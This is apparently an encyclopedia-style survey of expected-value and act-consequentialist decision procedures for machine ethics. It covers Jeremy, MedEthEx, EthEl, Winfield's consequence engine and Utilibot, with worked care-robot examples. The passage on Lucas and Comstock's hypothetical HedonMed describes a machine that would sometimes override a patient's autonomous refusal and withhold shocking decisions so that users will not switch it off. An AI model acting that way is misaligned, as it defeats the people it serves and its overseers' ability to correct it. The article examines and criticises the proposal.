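# Expected-value and act-consequentialist decision procedures for artificial moral agents

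## What it means for a machine to choose by consequences

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, try to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they act. They call such a machine, whether a robot or a piece of software, an artificial moral agent. The name does not imply that the machine is conscious or responsible for what it does. One long-standing proposal is that an artificial moral agent should list the actions it could take, estimate the results of each, assign a number to how good or bad each result would be, and choose the action with the best expected total.

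The case for giving machines a moral procedure began with practical worries. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) pointed to driverless trains, which were already running in Paris and Copenhagen. On a complicated enough network, an out-of-control train may one day have five railway workers ahead of it on one track and a child on the other. The control system will steer it onto one of the tracks whether or not the program represents the people on them. Designers cannot settle every such case beforehand, because hundreds of engineers in different companies work on the parts of a large system, and often none of them can predict how the whole will behave in a new situation. Allen and colleagues therefore argued that the machine itself needs some capacity to assess its options.

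They left open whether a machine could ever be a genuine moral agent and gave engineers the smaller task of making machines act as if they were. In a later interview, *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen (2010) took seriously the complaint that calling machines "agents" helps humans disown the consequences of their own technology, but thought the odd phrase might equally put users on their guard. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of systems researchers had built or specified, uses "ethical machine" instead because philosophers dispute what an agent is.

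### Which machines count, and how the ethics gets in

Many machines help or harm people without making anything like a moral choice. The philosopher James Moor classified them in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. His classification is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

Moor's weakest category is the ethical impact agent, a machine whose actions have moral consequences whether or not anybody intended them. One example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, usually about safety or security. For example, a cash machine checks the balance and limits the day's withdrawals, and a cockpit alarm sounds when the ground is near. The designers did the moral thinking and gave the machine fixed responses. An explicit ethical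 agent identifies the morally relevant information in many different situations and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, it acts from ethics, and not merely according to ethics. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something).

Moor recommended that research target explicit agents, since they are sophisticated enough to matter but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. Some object that nothing can do ethics without consciousness. Moor replied that a chess program lacks consciousness but plays good chess, because it receives adequate information about the game and processes it well. This reply answers the objection about consciousness, but it helps less with defining "well" in ethics, where nobody has written down what counts as winning. Allen and colleagues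 argued that the whole field has this problem, because engineers are good at building to a specification and moral behaviour has no clear one.

A machine that calculates expected value is an explicit agent on this scheme, because its program contains a scale of good and bad and applies it to each situation as it arises. However, Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, granted that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. A designer could run the whole calculation in advance, store the answers in a table, and ship a machine that only looks them up. For every situation in the table, this machine would behave exactly as the calculating machine would, even though it contains no scale of value.

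According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, the most influential answer to how ethics gets into a machine comes from a 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach, which distinguishes top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs. In top-down design, the builders translate a moral theory or a set of rules into a program. In bottom-up design, they supply examples or feedback and let the machine learn how to act. They might train a neural network on cases that people have labelled, or use reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Hybrid designs combine the two approaches.

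A top-down machine has its moral commitments written into its program, so people can predict what it will do and cite the rule that explains a decision. But moral theories are stated in general terms, and the programmer who fills in the detail may misrepresent them. A bottom-up machine does not need the programmer to fill in that detail, but it may learn the wrong rule or make mistakes in cases unlike those in its training data. A machine can choose by consequences under either approach. Programmers can write the scale of value by hand or have the machine learn it, and they can do the same for the predictions.

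### The rule and its terms

Act consequentialism holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better consequences. Act consequentialists can disagree about what makes consequences better. Act utilitarians judge them by well-being, counting everyone affected equally. In hedonistic act utilitarianism, which *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) calls the most popular version, the value of an act's consequences is the total pleasure they contain minus the total displeasure.

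"Consequences" has a very wide sense here. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, who put the view into symbols, include everything that follows from the act, however remote, so that each decision is a branching point in the history of the universe. Nobody knows in advance which branch will follow. The calculation therefore uses expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

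EV(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × V(o)

The rule is to choose the act a, from the set A of available acts, with the greatest expected value, EV(a). The letter o stands for one possible outcome of the act. P(o | a), read as "the probability of o given a", is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely that outcome is if the machine does a. For any one act, the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to 1. The value function V gives each outcome a number for how good or bad it is. To find EV(a), the machine multiplies each outcome's probability by its value, and the sign Σₒ means that it adds up these products for all the outcomes. If two acts tie for the highest total, the machine may choose either.

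Suppose a care robot notices that the woman it looks after has not got up by ten in the morning. It can phone her daughter now or wait an hour. There is one chance in ten that she has fallen; otherwise she is asleep. With some invented values, the sums look like this:

| Act | She has fallen (0.1) | She is asleep (0.9) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone now | −20 | −2 | −3.8 |
| Wait an hour | −60 | 0 | −6.0 |

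Phoning is the better choice, because −3.8 is less bad than −6. If the chance of a fall is only three in a hundred, the totals become −2.54 for phoning and −1.8 for waiting, so the robot should wait. The better choice changes at a probability of about one in twenty-one. A robot that slightly overestimated how often old people fall would pester the daughter every weekend, and no one could detect the mistake from the formula alone.

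In Card and Smith's version, P is the true probability, whatever anyone believes about it, but a real machine can only use its own estimate. This is one reason philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right whether or not anyone uses it to decide, from a decision procedure, the steps an agent follows to choose. If the woman was in fact asleep, phoning had worse consequences than waiting would have had. Phoning was therefore the wrong act judged by its actual results, even though the robot followed the procedure correctly. Someone can accept the criterion and still doubt that a machine should decide by calculating.

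Card and Smith name three inputs to the mathematics on which reasonable people may disagree: how good the outcomes are, what an act is likely to lead to, and how much the distant future should count. For the last, they add a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks the value of each later moment. At 0 only the immediate consequences count, and at 1 all times count equally. Deontological theories disagree more fundamentally, because they forbid or require certain acts whatever the consequences. In this notation, a prohibition removes acts from A before any values are added up.

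To apply the rule, a machine has to get through six steps:

1. List the options. This fixes A.
2. Predict the possible outcomes of each option and how probable they are.
3. Value each outcome for the people it affects.
4. Add those values across people, which gives V(o).
5. Allow for risk, that is, settle how much a small chance of something terrible should count. The formula does it by plain multiplication, and some philosophers think that too simple.
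6. Choose an option, normally the one with the highest score.

The care-robot example skipped over several of these steps. It gave the robot two options, but a real robot would have more, such as knocking on the bedroom door. The −2 for a needless phone call combines the daughter's fright and the mother's irritation, so somebody had already done steps 3 and 4 and recorded only the result.

### From Bentham's arithmetic to working programs

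The idea of doing ethics by calculation is far older than the computer. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classic form in the late eighteenth century, held that the theory involves "moral arithmetic". Anderson and Anderson explain that this arithmetic needs a scale for such things as the intensity and duration of the pleasure or displeasure each person is likely to receive. They add that a human following the theory would need the same information. The point has some force, because a lack of data would then be no special objection to machines, but it does not show that anyone can get the data.

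In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a 1991 talk published as a book chapter in 1995, the computer scientist James Gips listed the components a consequentialist robot could have: a way of describing the situation in the world, a way of generating possible actions, a means of predicting the situation each action would lead to, and a method of evaluating how good those situations are. Gips admitted that prediction would be extremely difficult, but he located the "ethical" component in the evaluation alone. That seems too narrow, because a robot that never generates the option of calling for help has a moral defect even if its evaluation function is excellent.

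Gips proposed evaluating consequences with a weighted sum, in which a measure of each person's well-being is multiplied by a weight for that person and the results are added. Equal weights give utilitarianism. A weight of 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else gives ethical egoism, which Gips noted simplifies the calculations but does not make for a pleasant person. The same code could therefore implement quite different moral outlooks if the weights were changed.

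Gips was not optimistic about building a consequentialist robot. Nobody knew how to predict pleasure or well-being in a form that could be added up, or even compared, between individuals, although consequentialist theories look at first like the most "scientific" candidates for a robot. Rule-based systems seemed more promising, although rules conflict and someone has to decide which takes priority. Gips also noticed that machines change the old objection that utilitarianism is too demanding for people, since the money spent on every restaurant dinner could have fed a starving child. Few humans live as moral saints, but a robot could, and a government or a philanthropist could release thousands of such robots into the world. People might not like the results, though, and Gips suggested that such a robot might serve best as an adviser.

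Colin Allen came to the subject from the philosophy of mind and the study of animal cognition. When invited to write for an artificial intelligence journal, Allen recruited an ethicist colleague, Gary Varner, and began with the technical question of whether a machine could compute the theories of Bentham, or of Immanuel Kant, who held that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow. Allen, Varner and Zinser published *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* in 2000. Ten years later, Allen held that no agent has time to compute all the consequences of an act, even with perfect information, so a moral agent also needs dispositions to react acceptably without computing. Consequences, duties and dispositions would all influence a decision, and none would take priority. This is a strong objection to a machine that tries to trace every consequence, but a weaker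 one to a machine that stops after the first few, provided it stops at a sensible point.

Programs that choose by consequences include Jeremy, a 2004 system that carries out Bentham's utilitarian calculation. To survey machine ethics, Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up related work, and kept 49 papers that built an ethical machine or described one in enough detail for someone else to build. Their table of moral theories has 50 entries because the paper on Jeremy also presents W.D., a duty-based program. Nine entries are purely consequentialist and fifteen purely deontological. Nearly all the consequentialist systems are act utilitarian, so the survey does not separate act utilitarianism from rule utilitarianism, which says to follow the rules that would maximise overall well-being.

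The rest of the table makes the deontological lead look smaller. Twelve entries are hybrids of two or more kinds of theory. Eleven of those have a consequentialist part, though rules take precedence in six of the eleven. Including hybrids, consequentialist reasoning appears in 20 entries and deontological reasoning in 24. Of the remaining entries, four let the user choose the theory, two work case by case without general principles, and eight are classified as ambiguous.

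These figures count papers, many of which only sketch an idea, and few authors supplied code. The sorting also took some judgement, and the two philosophers and a computer scientist who classified the theories could not agree on four papers after several rounds. When the team sent a draft to 45 of the systems' authors, 18 replied, and 12 of those asked for changes or extra citations, mostly minor. The figures date from 2020, and the newest paper in the table is from 2018, so the table describes the field before researchers began to build moral decision-makers out of large language models.

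## A program that does the whole calculation

The most straightforward attempt to turn the expected-value rule into software is Jeremy, a utilitarian program named after Jeremy Bentham. Two computer scientists, Michael Anderson and Chris Armen, wrote it with the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson. They explain in *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) that they began with hedonistic act utilitarianism because it was the one theory that clearly tries to make ethics computable.

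The user types in a description of an action and the name of a person it affects. Jeremy then asks for two rough estimates. The first is how the action would feel to that person, and the user picks one of five answers, which the program turns into numbers: very pleasurable (2), somewhat pleasurable (1), neither (0), somewhat displeasurable (−1) or very displeasurable (−2). The second is how likely the feeling is: very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). The user repeats this for every person and every action under consideration. Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the products:

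Total(a) = Σᵢ pleasureᵢ(a) × likelihoodᵢ(a)

Here i stands for one person, and the sum covers everyone the user has listed for action a. The program displays the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

The general formula for expected value sums over outcomes, whereas Jeremy sums over people. The total is the same as long as each person either has the one feeling the user entered or feels nothing, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. But if a robot wakes someone to take her medicine, she may be annoyed tonight and grateful tomorrow, and the user has to combine both reactions into a single rating.

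Bentham listed seven dimensions of a pleasure or pain: intensity, duration, certainty, how soon it comes, whether it tends to bring more of the same, whether it tends to bring the opposite, and how many people it reaches. Jeremy uses only intensity, certainty and the number of people. A minute of pain therefore counts the same as a year of it, unless the user adjusts the rating. The Andersons later restated the algorithm with duration, in days for instance, as a third factor in the product. Leaving out how soon a pain comes is easier to defend, since many utilitarians think when a pain occurs does not matter in itself.

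Jeremy does less than its formula suggests, because it only adds and compares values that the user supplies. Of the components that Gips listed for a consequentialist robot, the user provides the description of the situation, the possible actions and the predictions. The user also judges how good or bad each result would be for each person.

### A missed medicine

Suppose a care robot uses Jeremy's calculation at night. A resident has missed a dose of medicine and is asleep beside her husband. The robot can wake her or wait until morning. Waking her is very likely to annoy her somewhat, and somewhat likely to annoy her husband. If the robot waits, the missed dose might make her very unwell, but this is not very likely.

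| Act | Person | Rating | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake | Resident | −1 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wake | Husband | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wait | Resident | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 |

Waking scores −1.3 in total and waiting scores −0.4, so Jeremy waits. That is surely right if the medicine is a vitamin tablet. But if it prevents strokes, the user would still have to enter −2 for the harm of a missed dose, because the scale goes no lower. At a likelihood of 0.2, waking becomes the better choice only when that harm is worse than −6.5 (since 0.2 × −6.5 = −1.3). A stroke is plausibly more than six and a half times as bad as a disturbed night, but Jeremy cannot represent it as more than twice as bad.

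Jeremy would wait even if the worst harm on its scale were somewhat likely, because −2 × 0.5 is only −1. It would also wait if the user counted the husband's suffering from his wife's stroke, which brings the total for waiting to −0.8. Adding two children who would suffer as much as he would brings the total to −1.6, and Jeremy wakes her. A utilitarian will agree that the family's distress counts, but it is hard to believe that the program should let a childless woman sleep through the same danger.

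Now suppose the harm is −20 but its probability is one in a hundred. Waiting then scores −0.2, and the robot should let her sleep. Jeremy cannot represent this case either, since its lowest likelihood is 0.2. If a programmer extended the scale of harms down to −20 and left the likelihoods alone, waiting would score −4, and the robot would wake the couple over a very small risk. The original Jeremy gets this case right only because it understates the harm and overstates the probability, and the two errors partly cancel.

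These are faults in the program's input screen. The theory allows any number for a harm and any probability, and a better version of Jeremy could accept both. Someone would then have to know that a missed dose is twenty times as bad as being woken, and that the chance is one in a hundred rather than one in ten. At one in ten, waiting scores −2 and the robot should wake her.

### The case for letting machines calculate

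Anderson and colleagues thought that an ideal version of Jeremy might follow utilitarianism better than people do, assuming it had the same data a human would need. People estimate, whereas a machine would calculate strictly. They also favour themselves and those close to them, and overlook some of their options.

Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, goes further and argues that consequentialism is the most plausible foundation for any machine ethic. One reason is that it always gives a verdict, because a theory with a single standard cannot have duties that clash. A machine following Kantian rules has no way to rank two rules that conflict, and might stop. Della Foresta imagines two self-driving cars on a crowded motorway, one carrying five people and the other carrying one. A third vehicle is about to hit the car with five. If the cars can communicate and both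 count everyone equally, the second drives off the road to make room for the first. If the second car's maker has programmed it to put its own passenger first, it stays where it is, and at least five people come to harm. The example shows that impartial machines gain from sharing a rule, and that one partial machine can prevent the others from getting that benefit.

Reducing Suffering's *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* recommends preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied preferences, partly on the ground that other ethical systems are probably very hard to formalise. That is a reason to try the theory first, but it gives little reason to think the theory is true.

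The medicine example is a fair test of these advantages, and it shows that they are somewhat limited. Exact arithmetic made no difference, because anyone would have ranked −1.3 and −0.4 correctly. The error arose when the user had to describe a stroke as "very displeasurable". A nurse who did no calculation would wake the resident for a vital drug, and so would do better here than one who used the program.

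Jeremy is only partly impartial. It gives the husband's lost sleep the same weight as the resident's, but the user decides whose names to enter and how strongly to rate their feelings. A daughter filling in the form can therefore favour her mother without changing the program.

The claim that a machine will overlook no option holds up less well, because Jeremy compares only the actions the user has typed in. Perhaps the resident could wear a wristband that buzzes softly, which is not very likely to annoy her and would not disturb her husband. This option would score −0.2, better than both waking and waiting, but Jeremy would consider it only if somebody thought of it and typed it in.

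The resident's rest and her health conflict in this case, and the user settled that conflict by choosing the numbers before the program started. Jeremy will always return an answer, but that is no evidence that the answer is right.

Della Foresta also replies to the objection that a consequentialist machine would need to know nearly everything. The goal is a machine at least as good as a human moral agent, and people manage to be consistent consequentialists while knowing far less than a machine could. Machines could also use shortcuts, such as attending mainly to their immediate surroundings and heavily discounting distant effects. This is a good answer to worries about the remote future, but it doesn't help the care robot, because the facts it lacks are all local: what this drug does and what happens to this woman if she takes it six hours late.

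### Several duties instead of one sum

The Andersons and Armen gave up hedonistic act utilitarianism because of a different problem, which a finer scale would not have fixed. They wanted a theory that never contradicts itself, covers every dilemma, is possible to follow, and agrees with the intuitions of expert ethicists. In their view, hedonistic act utilitarianism meets the first three requirements but fails the last, because it can permit violating one person's rights, even killing one person to save five, when doing so yields more total net pleasure.

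Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held in 1930 that people have several prima facie duties, which they should try to satisfy but which a stronger duty can override. Ross's list includes keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, acting justly, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Ross offered no method beyond intuition for resolving conflicts between duties, and Anderson and colleagues worried that people would use this freedom to rationalise whatever they felt like doing. So the researchers tried to have a machine learn a method from cases on which ethicists agree.

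Their program MedEthEx (2006) advises on one type of dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment, and the health worker must either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal. The worker's duties are to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Each action gets a level for each duty, from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction). Only 18 combinations can arise, and the team trained the program on four of them. The levels below are in the order harm, good, autonomy. The totals in brackets are plain sums, which MedEthEx does not use.

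| Patient's refusal | Try again | Accept | Ethicists' answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | +2, +2, −1 (3) | −2, −2, +2 (−2) | Accept |
| Drug that only eases symptoms, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 (0) | 0, −1, +1 (0) | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, in denial of the cancer | +1, +1, −1 (1) | −1, −1, +1 (−1) | Try again |
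| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, out of depression | 0, +2, −1 (1) | 0, −2, +1 (−1) | Try again |

Adding up the levels gives the wrong answer in the first case, a tie in the second, and the ethicists' answer in the last two. Giving the duties different weights does not help. Anderson and colleagues remark that linear weights cannot express how the duties relate, and two of their training cases prove it. Let h, g and a be the weights of harm, good and autonomy. The chemotherapy case requires 2h + 2g > 2a, so h + g > a. The antibiotic case requires 3a > 4(h + g). Together they require 3a > 4a, which is impossible if a is positive.

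This shows that no weighted sum of these particular scores will reproduce what the ethicists think. It does not refute utilitarianism, because a utilitarian could keep the sum and give respect for a fully autonomous refusal a value far above 2.

MedEthEx instead used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for general rules covering all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. Each rule it learned sets minimum differences between the two actions on each duty, and satisfying any one rule settles the case. Under these rules, the health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm to any degree or severely violate the duty to do good. If the refusal is fully autonomous, no amount of harm to the patient outweighs it.

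The principle also gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases. Those answers came from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views the team took to reflect a general consensus. So the program's achievement was modest. It recovered, from very few examples, a rule already implicit in one body of judgements.

The Andersons then applied the principle to EthEl, an eldercare robot that reminds patients to take medicine. *Robot Be Good*, in Scientific American, describes a first version running on Nao, a small humanoid robot. An overseer, usually a doctor, enters when the patient should take the medicine, the greatest harm that could come from missing it, the greatest benefit that could come from taking it, and how long it would take for the harm to occur and for the benefit to be lost. The robot recalculates the levels of the three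 duties as time passes. It reminds the patient once the principle favours reminding, and emails the overseer if the patient still refuses and stands to suffer harm or lose a considerable benefit. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) later tested the general approach on a simulated and a real eldercare robot.

EthEl handles the stroke drug better than Jeremy does, because the overseer can mark the harm as serious and the robot then acts on that mark. But the overseer's entries include no probability, so the robot cannot directly distinguish a likely stroke from a one-in-a-hundred stroke. Its three duties are all owed to the patient, so they don't cover the husband's sleep.

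Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object to building on ethicists' intuitions at all. Experiments suggest that irrelevant features of a situation sway moral intuitions, and when ethicists disagree, the system has no agreed judgment to learn from. The Andersons answer that machines should not decide cases of disagreement on their own. Hooker and Kim point out that a machine may be unable to avoid deciding, since doing nothing is also a choice. This seems right for a robot standing beside a bed at night, unless it can call a nurse to decide.

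### A utilitarian machine that settles for good enough

Lucas and Comstock (2015), in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, want to bring the utilitarian machine back. They accuse the Andersons of begging the question. The Andersons praise Ross's theory for allowing needed exceptions, but whether the exceptions people ordinarily make are justified is one of the things a moral theory should settle. Lucas and Comstock propose satisficing hedonistic act utilitarianism, in which an act has to bring about enough happiness and need not bring about the most. A draft of their chapter states the argument in three lines:

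1. Humans have a single duty that overrides all others: to bring about enough expected welfare.
2. Whatever duties humans have, artificial agents have too, and they have no others.
3. So the single overriding duty of an artificial agent is also to bring about enough expected welfare.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so everything depends on whether they are true.

Premise 1 needs a definition of "enough", and Lucas and Comstock's is surprisingly strict. A decision is adequate if it makes some people happier without causing anyone unhappiness. Neither option in the medicine example meets this standard. Waking the resident deprives her and her husband of some sleep, while waiting makes nobody happier and puts her at risk. A machine that took the definition literally would have no permissible act here. Lucas and Comstock also contradict the definition when they say that a doctor should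 leave Paul in mild pain if Peter needs the medicine to survive.

A looser reading would set a minimum total. With the stroke drug at −20 and a stroke likelihood of 0.2, waking her scores −1.3 and waiting scores −4. If the minimum is −2, the robot must wake her. If it is −5, both options are good enough, and the robot may let her sleep despite the risk of a stroke. The choice therefore depends on the minimum, which Lucas and Comstock do not specify. They also require that no informed and reasonable person could reject the choice, which is a different test from counting happiness. The draft ends by giving machines the duty "to produce the greatest good", which returns to maximising.

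They do answer the complaint that nobody can put numbers on moral values. A man who arrives fifteen minutes late for a friend's wedding and offers him $15 has misunderstood friendship. But patients also balk when asked to rate their pain from 1 to 10, and they usually find a number after some thought. The Andersons' machines need numbers too. Both points have some force, but a utilitarian sum also requires knowing whether a pain of 6 is twice as bad as a pain of 3 and whether the wife's 3 equals the husband's, which neither point establishes. MedEthEx, by contrast, compares levels within each duty and never adds harm to autonomy.

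Lucas and Comstock miss this difference. They describe EthEl as adding up its three duty values and picking the action with the higher total, but that method would give the wrong answer in the antibiotic case. Hooker and Kim seem to make the same assumption. They say the Andersons would have to score a violation of autonomy at −10,001 to keep small benefits to ten thousand people from outweighing the protection of one person. A rule doesn't need such a score if it lets a fully autonomous refusal override the other scores, however large they are.

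The draft offers little argument for consequentialism itself, so Premise 1 is closer to a starting point than to something Lucas and Comstock have shown. They say that they lack the space to defend it, and that rival theories rest on assumptions they find more questionable, such as a divine lawgiver or a fixed human nature. Ross's theory needs neither, although it does need self-evident moral truths, which they also doubt.

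The two approaches differ less in practice than in theory. Lucas and Comstock imagine a future machine, HedonMed, which at first gives much the same advice as EthEl and falls back on rules of thumb when it lacks time or information, an idea they take from R. M. Hare. HedonMed gives weight to autonomy because people are happier when they feel in control of their lives. On rare occasions it would override a fully autonomous patient for the sake of welfare, which EthEl would never do. The two machines could therefore disagree about the man who refuses the antibiotic on religious grounds. Anyone who is sure that the doctor must accept his decision, however much his death reduces happiness, has a reason to reject premise 1. Lucas and Comstock would answer that better information may one day change such intuitions. It may, but HedonMed would be a poor source of that information, because they also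 design it to withhold any decision so shocking that its users would switch it off.

In defence of premise 2, Lucas and Comstock say they can think of only one plausible extra duty for a machine, which is always to defer to human judgement. They reject it because human judgement is prone to prejudice, but the same fallible humans would set HedonMed's initial values. They also do not consider a more moderate duty, which is to ask a human when the decision is close or the inputs are doubtful. A robot whose answer changes when a probability moves from one in a hundred to one in ten has good reason to ask, while a nurse who already knows the drug may not.

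Machines might also lack permissions that humans have. Grau (2009), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, discusses the objection that utilitarianism attacks people's integrity by asking them to set aside the commitments that give their lives meaning. On this view, a man who sees his wife and a stranger in danger should not need an impartial justification for saving his wife. Strict impartiality may be too much to ask of the man but fair to ask of a robot, which has no spouse and can be designed without projects of its own. This counts against premise 2 but makes a utilitarian robot look more reasonable. Grau still concludes that robots should not treat humans as utilitarians would, because people have the same rights whether a human or a robot is acting.

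Hooker and Kim deny that present machines have duties. They treat the programmer as the agent and ask which rules a human may ethically put into a machine. If they are right, premise 2 is false, but utilitarianism could still be the correct theory for the programmer. A utilitarian programmer would have to consider the effects of running the same program in thousands of bedrooms, where users sometimes enter the wrong number, and might well decide not to install Jeremy.

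## Listing the options and predicting their outcomes

Jeremy's user typed in every option and estimated every result. A robot that moves among people has to do both itself, often within a second or so. The roboticist Alan Winfield long thought that nobody could build such a moral machine. In the talk *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) recalls changing his mind after thinking about very simple good deeds. If you see a stranger about to step into a hole in the pavement, you will probably intervene. This takes both goodwill and the ability to predict what will happen to the stranger if you do nothing. Robots could get that ability from a simulator, the software engineers routinely use to test a robot's program before running it on the real machine.

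### The consequence engine

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a robot that uses a simulator, called a consequence engine, while it moves. Every half second, the engine takes the current positions of the robot and anyone nearby, simulates each action the robot could take next, and predicts where everyone would end up. Another component gives each predicted result a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A short rule then determines which actions the robot's ordinary controller may carry out. The simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so it can simulate 300 seconds in half a second, which the team divided among about 30 actions, looking 10 seconds ahead for each.

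Their illustration has only four actions. A robot and a human are both heading for a hole, and only the robot can detect it.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the human before she reaches the hole |
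| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the human falls in |

The rule has two branches:

- If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, allow the actions that are safe for the robot.
- Otherwise, allow the action or actions that leave the human in the least danger.

In the example, the human's danger depends on what the robot does, so the robot goes ahead right and bumps into her.

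This rule puts human safety first and never adds the two columns together. In the example, adding them would lead to the same choice, because going ahead right also has the lowest total (8, against 10, 20 and 10). But if the collision would badly damage the robot, raising its own danger score from 4 to 7, the total for going ahead right would be 11, and a machine that minimised total danger would stand still and let the woman fall. Under the rule, the robot would still bump into her, and it would even destroy itself if that reduced her danger from 10 to 9.

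The engine also does not calculate expected value, because it predicts a single future for each action and assigns it no probability. It does choose actions by their consequences, but only one kind of consequence counts. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* reports a philosopher's judgment that the robot can take one kind of moral consideration into account, which is a much weaker claim than that it can choose the right action all things considered.

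### One rescue, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. Robot A had the engine, while robot H stood in for the human and drove straight towards a "hole", a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The e-puck's computer was too weak to run the simulator, so the engine ran on a laptop linked by wi-fi, and an external tracking system supplied the robots' positions. A's options were 30 points on a grid around the hole and A's goal.

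On its own, A avoided the hole in every run. When the team added H, A left its course each time and cut across H's path. H's obstacle avoidance then turned H away from the hole, and A carried on to its goal. Besides prediction, a programmed pull towards any robot in danger contributed to this success. The team considered the pull not strictly necessary, but it made A react much faster.

The team then added a second stand-in human, H2, which was as far from the hole as H was. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the counts for 33 runs. A saved both robots in 3 runs, only one in 16 runs and neither in 14 runs, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

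In the 14 failures, A had time to save one of the two robots, but it set off towards one, turned towards the other, and reached neither in time. Winfield calls this dithering. The engine starts over every half second and keeps no record of what A was already doing, so when two rescues look equally good, a tiny change in position can reverse the choice. Many of the successes were partly luck, because the robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, and the engine sometimes detected danger to one of them first.

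To stop dithering, the robot needs a way to break ties and a reason to stick with its choice. A reader of Winfield's blog quoted Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing two equal harms picks one at random and then keeps to it. Picking at random would not be enough alone, since a robot that chose again every half second would still zigzag. Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out any rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should be based on ethics, not engineering. That is a good reason not to program a preference for one kind of person over another, but a weaker reason to leave out the commitment to finish a rescue, because nobody who cares about both people would prefer to save neither.

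A later robot, described in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), partly solved this problem. The experiments used two Nao humanoids, one again standing in for a human. About once a second, the software scored the options, and it imposed the best one only if it beat the next best by at least 0.2. This prevents switching over trivial differences. Taken literally, however, the rule would also prevent the robot from starting a rescue when two people are in exactly equal danger, since neither rescue would score 0.2 higher than the other. Requiring the margin only for abandoning a rescue already under way would be better. The experiments had only one stand-in human, so they did not test the two-person case.

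The experiments tested whether the robot would put protecting humans first, obeying them second and protecting itself third, as Asimov's laws require. When the stand-in human was in no danger and gave no order, the robot avoided a dangerous spot. When ordered to go there, it went. When the human walked towards danger, the robot blocked the way, even if it had been ordered to go elsewhere, and then carried out the order. The scoring again used priorities. If an option would leave the human within about 36 centimetres of the dangerous spot, only the human's safety counted. Beyond that distance, the human counted as safe, and the score depended on the robot's safety and whether it had obeyed.

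### Predicting with probabilities

In *The Utilibot Project* (2005), Christopher Cloos designed, on paper, a household robot that would take into account how likely each outcome was. The first version would look after one person in a laboratory home full of sensors. That person would fill in a medical questionnaire and wear a monitor that sent the robot readings such as heart rhythm and blood pressure.

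Two Bayesian networks would track the person's health and the hazards in the home. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities, such as the probability of a stroke given high blood pressure, or of a fall given a wet kitchen floor. The networks would update their estimates as new readings arrived and predict the person's next state from the current one. Another network would add the robot's possible actions and the value of each result, on a scale from −1000 for death to +1000 for ideal vital signs.

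Cloos saw that the best action now often depends on what the robot will do next, so scoring one action at a time is not enough. The design therefore includes a Markov decision process, a model that gives a reward for being in each situation and the probability of each situation that could follow when the robot takes a given action in a given situation. The robot can use this model to work out the best action for every situation it might enter.

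Cloos suggests that before mopping the floor, Utilibot might ask whether the user will be going into the kitchen in the next twenty minutes. Suppose a clean floor is worth 5, a fall is worth −800, and the interruption of being asked is worth −1. If the robot mops now, there is a 0.2 chance that the user walks in while the floor is wet, and a 0.1 chance that she then falls. Mopping now therefore has an expected value of 5 − (0.2 × 0.1 × 800), or −11. Leaving the floor dirty scores 0. If the robot asks and her answer is reliable, it can mop safely in the 80% of cases when she is staying out. Asking therefore has an expected value of −1 + (0.8 × 5), or 3, which makes it the best option. A robot that counted only the immediate effect of asking would score it −1 and never ask.

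Utilibot would handle uncertainty and sequences of actions much better than the consequence engine, but it would need far more information. Winfield's team had to supply a map and some simple physics. Cloos needed medical statistics, expert estimates and a period of observing the user, and still limited the first version to one person and a few household tasks.

### Options missing from the list

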